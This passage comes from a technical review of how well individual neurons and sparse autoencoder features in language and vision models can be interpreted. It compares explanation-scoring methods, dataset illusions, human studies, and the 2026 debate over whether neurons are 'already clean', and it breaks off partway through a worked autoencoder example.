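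Huang and colleagues describe how a bad explanation can get a high score. If a neuron fires only on "2000", for example, the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" has a precision of 0.50. But "2001" is rare in ordinary text, so a score based on five random texts will almost never reflect the mistake.

Their examples suggest that different errors have different causes:

- One neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but fired about as strongly on words like "major" and "enormous". The explainer is at fault here, since "words for the size of a change" would have covered both. At least 6 of the 100 explanations that they inspected for missed firings involved opposites.
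- A neuron for "days of the week" was silent on days that didn't follow the word "on", and it fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. This also looks like a mistake by the explainer, because the preposition accounts for both errors.
- In most cases, the missed firings had a theme of their own that was unrelated to the explanation. Here the neuron is at fault, because it is polysemantic.

The explanations are also often vague. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, so any count of errors depends on how someone settles such questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

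Their test was strict in counting any activation above zero as a firing, whereas OpenAI claimed only that the high-scoring explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the missing recall may therefore come from weak firings that hardly affect the model. Weak firings wouldn't explain the low precision, because a neuron that doesn't activate on a third of the examples that match its explanation doesn't fit that explanation at any threshold.

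Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their explanations. They used tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, copied the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserted them into the run with 2023. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

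They did this for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations tied them to it, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, the top 6% and so on. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons, with numbers the only exception. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

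The explanations therefore failed to pick out neurons that did carry the concepts. This is evidence against the explainer and the score, although the better method had the advantage of choosing neurons by their activations on the test sentences. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, so even an accurate explanation of one neuron reveals little about how the model handles a concept like "location".

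### One unit, four datasets

An explanation can fit a neuron perfectly on one collection of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used in a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

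The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were all questions about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described events and began with a date. The ones from the novels showed characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Any one of these sets would support a confident explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations would all differ.

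Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions. For each neuron, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token standing for the whole sentence, rather than the hidden units of an MLP layer. In a transformer, such coordinates belong to the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged axes, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The study is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, but it shows how easily people find meaning in top examples, a lesson that applies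 to any unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each source covers only a narrow part of what people write, and BERT's vectors for the four sources overlap so little that a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one tight cluster and resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Third, people see patterns that may not be there. Some annotators found a pattern for about half of the directions they looked at, while others found one for nearly all.

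Some of the units' apparent meaning was real, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single source of text, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four sources, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. So most of what the units seemed to track was specific to one kind of text.

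The fault here lies mainly with the explainer, a person who had ten sentences from one source. No score based on texts from that same source would reveal it.

### Which scores detect a bad explanation

Researchers have used many measures besides correlation, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 existing methods all compute a score from two lists, one of the unit's activations on a set of inputs and one of whether the concept is present in each input.

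Their simplest example is a unit that fires on pets. The inputs are six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the first three. The last column is the overlap score from Network Dissection, which here is the number of inputs that have both the concept and a firing, divided by the number that have either:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
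| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision. Only the overlap score ranks "pet" above the other labels. In a very common test, people look at a unit's top images and judge whether they match a label. This measures only recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

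Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that any measure should pass. Both start with the correct concept for a unit. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units, and a measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test.

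Only 5 of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because real units fire rarely. Accuracy, for example, is the share of inputs on which the explanation is right about whether the unit fires. For a unit that fires on one input in a thousand, the explanation "never fires" is 99.9% accurate.

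Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but failed the extra labels test with top-and-random sampling. In that test, making the concept twice as broad as it should have been lowered the score for only 60% of the real units. Top-and-random sampling includes too many strong firings, which makes the score behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use this problem with the sampling, rather than with the correlation formula, to explain why Huang and colleagues found that explanations with such high scores were so poor.

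They describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the "Canada" neuron shows why. Their missing labels test deletes labels at random, which removes them from many strong firings and lowers the score. The labels missing from "Canada" all belong to the weaker firings. Correlation is one of the measures that passed, but with an activation of 2 on those tokens, it is still 0.96 over the full million tokens.

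A score can also be unreliable because it comes from too few inputs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats explaining a neuron as machine learning in reverse, because it means searching for a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human label. Standard results about learning from limited data then apply to neuron explanations too.

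Suppose a method picks whichever of |*C*| candidate concepts scores best on *n* random inputs. For accuracy, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

true score of chosen concept ≥ true score of best concept − 2*r*, where *r* = √( ln(2|*C*| / *δ*) / 2*n* )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and *δ* = 0.05, *r* is 0.023, so the chosen concept's score is within 0.05 of the best one's. The guarantee is much weaker for rare concepts if the measure uses only inputs containing the concept, as precision does in Huang and colleagues' sense. In that case *n* is the number of those inputs, so a concept that appears in one input in a thousand leaves *n* = 10. Then 2*r* is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing, because no score can be off by more than 1. Accuracy gave the most stable results in Yan and colleagues' simulations but failed both of the tests above, and a score can be stable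 because it hardly responds to the explanation.

To measure how stable an explanation is, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and explain the neuron with each. They report the smallest group of concepts that covers at least 95 of the 100 explanations. On an image classifier, one existing method kept giving the same concrete labels, while another gave varied and more abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". When a neuron gets different labels from nearly the same data, the explanation method is a likely cause, though a neuron with several meanings could also get varied labels.

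They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the reported group contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats all the others by a fixed margin. A polysemantic neuron may have no such concept. The procedure also wouldn't have exposed the illusion in BERT, because all 100 datasets come from the same source. The guarantees guard against bad luck in sampling, but they don't establish whether the best available explanation is any good.

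### Separating bad units from bad explanations

Either the unit or the explainer can cause a low score, and the score alone doesn't show which. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people find out. They tested it on 16,384 SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They didn't test it on neurons, but they say most of the procedure would work for them too.

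For each latent, the tool shows 20 texts from across the latent's range of activations, along with explanations by three language models and several scores. An expert decides whether the explanations fit and, if they don't, looks for the reason. The explainers may have missed a pattern in spelling or word form, or in topic or tone. If the texts have no visible pattern, the latent is "noisy". A separate category covers pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as one that fires on "state" and another that fires on all other words beginning with "sta".

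Three experts each spent about two hours labelling between 85 and 106 latents by hand. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the remaining latents. By these estimates, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained, 43% to 46% were noisy, and only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explanation missed. Poor fits therefore came from noisy latents far more often than from missed patterns.

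The exact shares are uncertain. To check the labels, one of the researchers and a language model relabelled 233 latents in about eight hours. Compared with these new labels, the classifiers' labels had F1 scores of only 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' hand-assigned labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The three experts' combined labels scored 0.62. Among the hand-labelled latents, noisy ones still outnumbered missed patterns, but by a ratio of only between two and four to one.

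The "noisy" category may also include patterns that nobody recognised. One expert first decided that the explanation "missing" didn't fit a latent, but changed the label after noticing phrases like "citation omitted" in its texts. Kim and colleagues add that polysemantic units may need their own category.

The experts were better at identifying bad units than the scores were. When Kim and colleagues used score thresholds alone, 58% of the noisy latents passed as well explained, so a plausible-sounding explanation can evidently score well even when the unit has no real pattern.

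### What people can recognise in vision models

Researchers can also test whether the difficulty comes from neurons by giving the same people the same task with a different unit. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) did this with AlexNet in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They compared the network's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of what the network does, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret.

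This is consistent with the Network Dissection result for AlexNet, because neurons can match human concepts better than random directions do but less well than carefully chosen directions.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison, with 481 people in three experiments. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time. For some participants the units were neurons, and for others they were directions from a learned dictionary. The researchers built this dictionary by splitting activations into a few non-negative parts, a method related to sparse autoencoders but different from them.

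| Experiment | Network | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment addressed a flaw in the first. If all the activating images show dogs and none of the others do, people can answer correctly by picking the dog, without noticing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same or related categories. The gap between neurons and dictionary directions grew from 5 percentage points to 9. They kept this control for the third experiment but say it only partly solved the problem.

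The dictionary's advantage was larger in deeper layers of both networks. Differences between explainers can't account for the advantage, because people were the explainers in both conditions. This is good evidence that some of the difficulty lies in the neurons, and it agrees with the human ratings of neurons and SAE latents that Bricken and colleagues collected for a language model. But the advantage is modest. People were right about neurons more than three times out of four, which would be impossible if most neurons looked like random mixtures. The task also used only images from the extremes of each unit's activity, so a neuron like the one for "Canada" would have passed easily.

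## The case that most neurons can be read after all

People interpreted neurons in vision models fairly well, but in 2023 GPT-4 produced a good explanation for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata started that project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that pessimism about interpreting neurons was a mistake and that researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, published measurements a month later.

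The case rests on four claims: a model uses only a few of its neurons at a time, most neurons have one main function, a short description can predict when a neuron fires, and a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is simpler than the mix of inputs that make it fire. Any of these could be true without the others. Goodfire has a commercial interest in all four, but some of the best evidence comes from elsewhere.

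### How few neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Harder versions put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

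They measured the margin *m* by which the model's score for the right verb form exceeds its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

The second measure, completeness, uses the same formula, except that the first term is the margin when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the margin in favour of the right form is 5 points for the full model and 1 point with everything ablated. A circuit that gives a margin of 4.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the margin without the circuit is 1.2, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05, which means the circuit contains nearly everything that matters.

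About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336 each) were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures. The count may be a little high, because the same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

Earlier researchers comparing neurons with SAEs had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. The layer's last step, the down projection, computes this output by multiplying each neuron's output vector by its activation and adding up the results. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

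Suppose, for example, that only one neuron in a layer is active, with an activation of 4 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). One number describes the layer's activity before the down projection, but describing it afterwards takes four, (2, −2, 2, 2), and dropping any of them distorts the neuron's effect. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates rather than four. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis, which the summed output lacks.

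The rest of the improvement came from a better way to choose neurons. A common method, Integrated Gradients, moves each activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The parent") to its value on the real one, and averages its estimated effect on the margin along the way. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by switching to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and estimates every neuron's effect in a single backward pass. They used the approximations only to choose the neurons, which they then tested in the original model, so a poor approximation couldn't have inflated the result.

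This is strong evidence that the 200 neurons account for one narrow decision, the choice between "is" and "are". The ablated neurons keep their average activations, so they can still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone can say what each of the 200 does.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router picked to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

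Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058, and a typical *p* of 0.50 would fall to about 0.47. But the average could also rise by 0.058 if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the loss on the remaining one rose by 5.8, which would make the right token about 330 times less likely. The Goodfire results also depend on which texts the researchers test, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but people want interpretability mainly for behaviour that nobody expected.

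A direct reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. This group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold:

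| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the rise may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance. I doubt this explains a twentyfold rise.

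286,000 neurons are far too many to read for anyone who wants to follow everything the model does at one token. But loss depends on everything that goes into a prediction, so a narrower question may need far fewer neurons, as with the 200 for subject-verb agreement. The count also doesn't directly measure how clean the neurons are, since each of the 286,000 could have a single job.

The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept counts only neurons in the chosen experts, 320 of 4,096 in each layer. It leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons all stayed on. With those included, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. (This implies roughly 500 neurons in each layer's shared expert, since 820 is about 18% of 4,600.) Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, and keeping 12%, still a small minority, is then enough to stay within the same limit.

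The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that received only punctuation would seem to be full of punctuation neurons, even if those neurons would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

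### What counts as one job

Even if only a few neurons matter at a time, they are very hard to read if each does several unrelated things. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also have minor offshoots, and that around 7% do two related things. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%.

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, which later layers can distinguish. It is also lenient, because a neuron that activates positively for one thing and negatively for something unrelated counts as two interpretable poles. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of responding to only one thing, only 81% of neurons would have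 two such poles, and many of those neurons could still respond to two unrelated things.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron fires most strongly on Donald Trump, but more weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. A *Titanic* neuron also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The audit can also make a neuron seem harder to interpret than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", and the audit tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

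Tigges and colleagues use a less subjective method to count a neuron's functions. They trace which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons its output affected, then group firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. In one example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

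*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already split neurons' activity by their connections, to turn polysemantic neurons into "pure features". Dreyer and colleagues saw neurons that needed splitting, whereas Tigges and colleagues see interpretable neurons with a few modes, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. *NeuronScope* separates single neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into several clusters of meaning. One neuron had a cluster for causes and another for the use of prepositions, which could be two functions or one function that involves a few common words.

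Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes a longer chain in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might come to detect other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

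Such chains are weak evidence on their own, because a determined person can link almost any two things in four or five steps. One control would be to pick firings from different neurons at random and see how often the same judge finds a chain between them. The training history is better evidence because it can show that the neuron really acquired its responses in that order. Cammarata reports seeing this pattern everywhere he has looked. Still, knowing how a neuron came to fire on broccoli doesn't mean we could have predicted it. Someone told only that the neuron detects yellow flowers would wrongly expect it not to fire on broccoli.

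Other researchers have been harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person could name the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

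### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Much of the essay is about InceptionV1 and its neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone reports that the neuron's positive pole also fires for pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, and that its negative pole responds to round things such as balls and wheels.

On this account, the older tools made neurons look harder to read than they are. Researchers used to search for the image that activated a neuron most strongly, and because InceptionV1's training data contain so many cats and dogs, the search tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata keeps the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also examines what drives the neuron negative.

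The V-shape account explains images that "cats and cars" doesn't, which counts in its favour. But the evidence is still a theme that someone saw in a set of images, and people have also seen themes in images chosen using random directions. Measuring how well "V shape" predicts the neuron's activation over a large set of ordinary images would be more convincing.

Cammarata also withdraws an example he and others published in 2020. In it, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across a group of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. If so, the example isn't evidence for superposition, which requires that the network can still recover the features it has packed together. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published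 another circuit like it.

The most impressive vision result comes from comparing architectures. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This held across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

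In another experiment, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the layer. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, this one should have. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons remained readable and that each responded to a broader range of inputs. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

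Curve detectors are a weaker test of superposition than they seem. In the toy models, networks gave features overlapping directions only when the features were rare. When features were common, the networks dropped the less important ones. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, so the theory predicts little superposition in a layer of curve detectors, however small the layer is.

Language has far more rare features, and the older evidence from language models is harder to reinterpret. For example, there is no obvious equivalent of a V shape for the Pythia neuron that fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

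### Predicting a neuron from its description

It is easier to check whether a description predicts a neuron's behaviour than to decide whether the neuron has "one job", which will always involve some judgment. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, which a judge model then had to use in three ways.

The judge first had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast, because it rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado, but its description reads "US states". The table shows how that description would do on 50 passages that mention Colorado and 50 that don't, if 4% of random passages name some state:

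| The 50 other passages | Correct on Colorado | Correct on the others | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random text | 50 | 48 | 98% |
| Passages about other states | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The wrong description scores above 95% in the first row but no better than chance in the second. Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test is meant to catch this kind of error.

An accuracy of 95% can also mean little when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and a judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also flags 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. The description can still be useful, but it is much less reliable than "95% accurate" suggests.

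The second use was simulation, in which the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The predictions then replaced the real activations in the model, as in Bills and colleagues' ablation score. This avoided 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron causes.

The 73% is a share of the damage that could be restored, not of all the damage. If the most anyone could restore were 80%, the simulation would have undone 58% of the total (0.73 × 0.80). The 73% also covers only strong activations. This focus makes sense because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But a description that works in that range may fail on the other 94% of activations, and a rare behaviour could depend on those.

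Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write new text that would make the neurons fire, and they fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is difficult to do with a description that merely fits a few examples, so the result shows that the descriptions get the neurons' strongest triggers right, but not that they are complete. A neuron that fires on "Canada" and, nearly as strongly, on 700 unrelated words would pass this test just as easily.

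These descriptions appear to be much better than those of 2023, but nobody can tell how much better from the published scores, because an average correlation of 0.15 and a 73% recovery of damage are different quantities, measured on different parts of a neuron's range.

### What a neuron writes

Most attempts to interpret neurons start from the inputs that make them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellows programme at Anthropic, instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the output.

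One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A researcher who read the vector without checking the activation's sign would look in the opposite direction from "John".

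To put output vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to express. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the measurement. One nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer. If *d* is a neuron's output vector and *U* is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, then

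token scores = *U J d*

The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron writes, including in early layers, where its effect has to pass through everything that comes later.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result matters even though the test may seem too easy. A neuron's output vector never changes, so "John" in one context can't become "purple" in another. If many neurons served two unrelated features that called for different outputs, each neuron's one vector would have to contain both, and the lens should have shown mixtures more often.

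However, the lens expresses everything in tokens, so it may miss a contribution that no word describes, such as a position in a list. It is also an average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values at some positions corrupt it. "John" may also be one word rather than one concept, like "bank", whose neurons respond to the spelling regardless of meaning.

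Shone and Dunlap also answer two objections to interpreting neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer, so a vector's meaning in layer 10 wouldn't hold in layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that this was true, because they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" and test neurons as detectors and auditing tools.

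Knowing what each neuron reads and writes isn't enough to interpret the connections between neurons. Two neurons have a strong connection in the weights if the output vector of one points along the input vectors of the other. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so many of these overlaps are accidental. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call them interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They can connect two units that are never active together, which suggests a role that doesn't exist. Turner and colleagues regard neurons as polysemantic, but they expect this problem even with perfectly monosemantic units. Tracing connections on real text, as Tigges and colleagues do, avoids many of these misleading connections, but the findings then hold only for the kinds of text they traced.

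Some concepts may also be too large for one neuron. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that models represent the days of the week as points on a loop and years as points along a curve. On an evenly spaced loop, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A simple ReLU neuron that reads the direction for Wednesday would output 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 on other days. "Midweek" would describe this neuron well, but working out which day comes three days after Tuesday relies on the arrangement of all seven days, which no single neuron's description would mention.

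### Why the results differ so much from those of 2023

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had people rate neurons from a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Going from there, or from OpenAI's 1.7%, to 90% in three years would be remarkable if the numbers measured the same thing. They differ in at least four ways:

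| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 XL and a one-layer model | Modern Qwen and Llama models |
| Tool | GPT-4 or a person reading example texts | Agents running experiments, circuit tracing, the J-lens |
| Firing range | Strong activations mixed with random text | Mostly the strongest activations of either sign |
| Standard | A description that predicts activations | One main job, a few modes, or one concept in the output |

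Cammarata credits better tools and modern models with making neurons readable. For image classifiers, there is good evidence that the model matters. Changing the architecture while keeping the size and data fixed made the last layer readable, and the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. The evidence is weaker for language models. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Bills and colleagues' explanation scores fell as models grew.

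Better tools surely explain part of the change. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations improved when it could test them against counterexamples, and newer agents can run many more of these tests. The J-lens finds a common theme, such as "John", that no collection of inputs would reveal.

The change in standard may matter just as much. A neuron that fires only on full stops, strongly on some and weakly on others for no visible reason, clearly responds to one thing. It would still get a low correlation, because a simulator couldn't predict how strongly it fires each time. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and faintly to a dozen others would pass an audit of strong activations but partly fail a test that includes all activations.

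Running the 2026 agents on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring procedure on Qwen3-32B would separate the effect of the model from the effects of the tool and the standard. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which may come sooner.

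## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what the autoencoder leaves out

In 2023, most neurons in language models looked unreadable, so many researchers searched for units that were easier to interpret instead of better descriptions of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to recover, from recorded activations, the overlapping feature directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts. Its units are often easier to read than neurons, but together they only approximate the layer's activity, which the neurons' activations give exactly.

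### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list of numbers *z*, one for each latent, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x′* = *Dz* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *E* holds the weights with which one latent reads the activation. Each column of *D* is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction *x′*. The vectors *b* and *c* are biases, and a negative number in *c* keeps a latent silent until its input is strong enough. Training minimises

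loss = |*x* − *x′*|² + *λ* × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, *x* − *x′*. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and so favours reconstructions that use few latents. The directions in *D* all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

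Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 3.4 and 3.7 on some token, and an SAE with three latents. To keep the sums short, let *b* be zero, let every entry of *c* be −1, and let *λ* be 2:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Weights · *x* | With bias | After ReLU | Direction | Adds to *x′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, −1) | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
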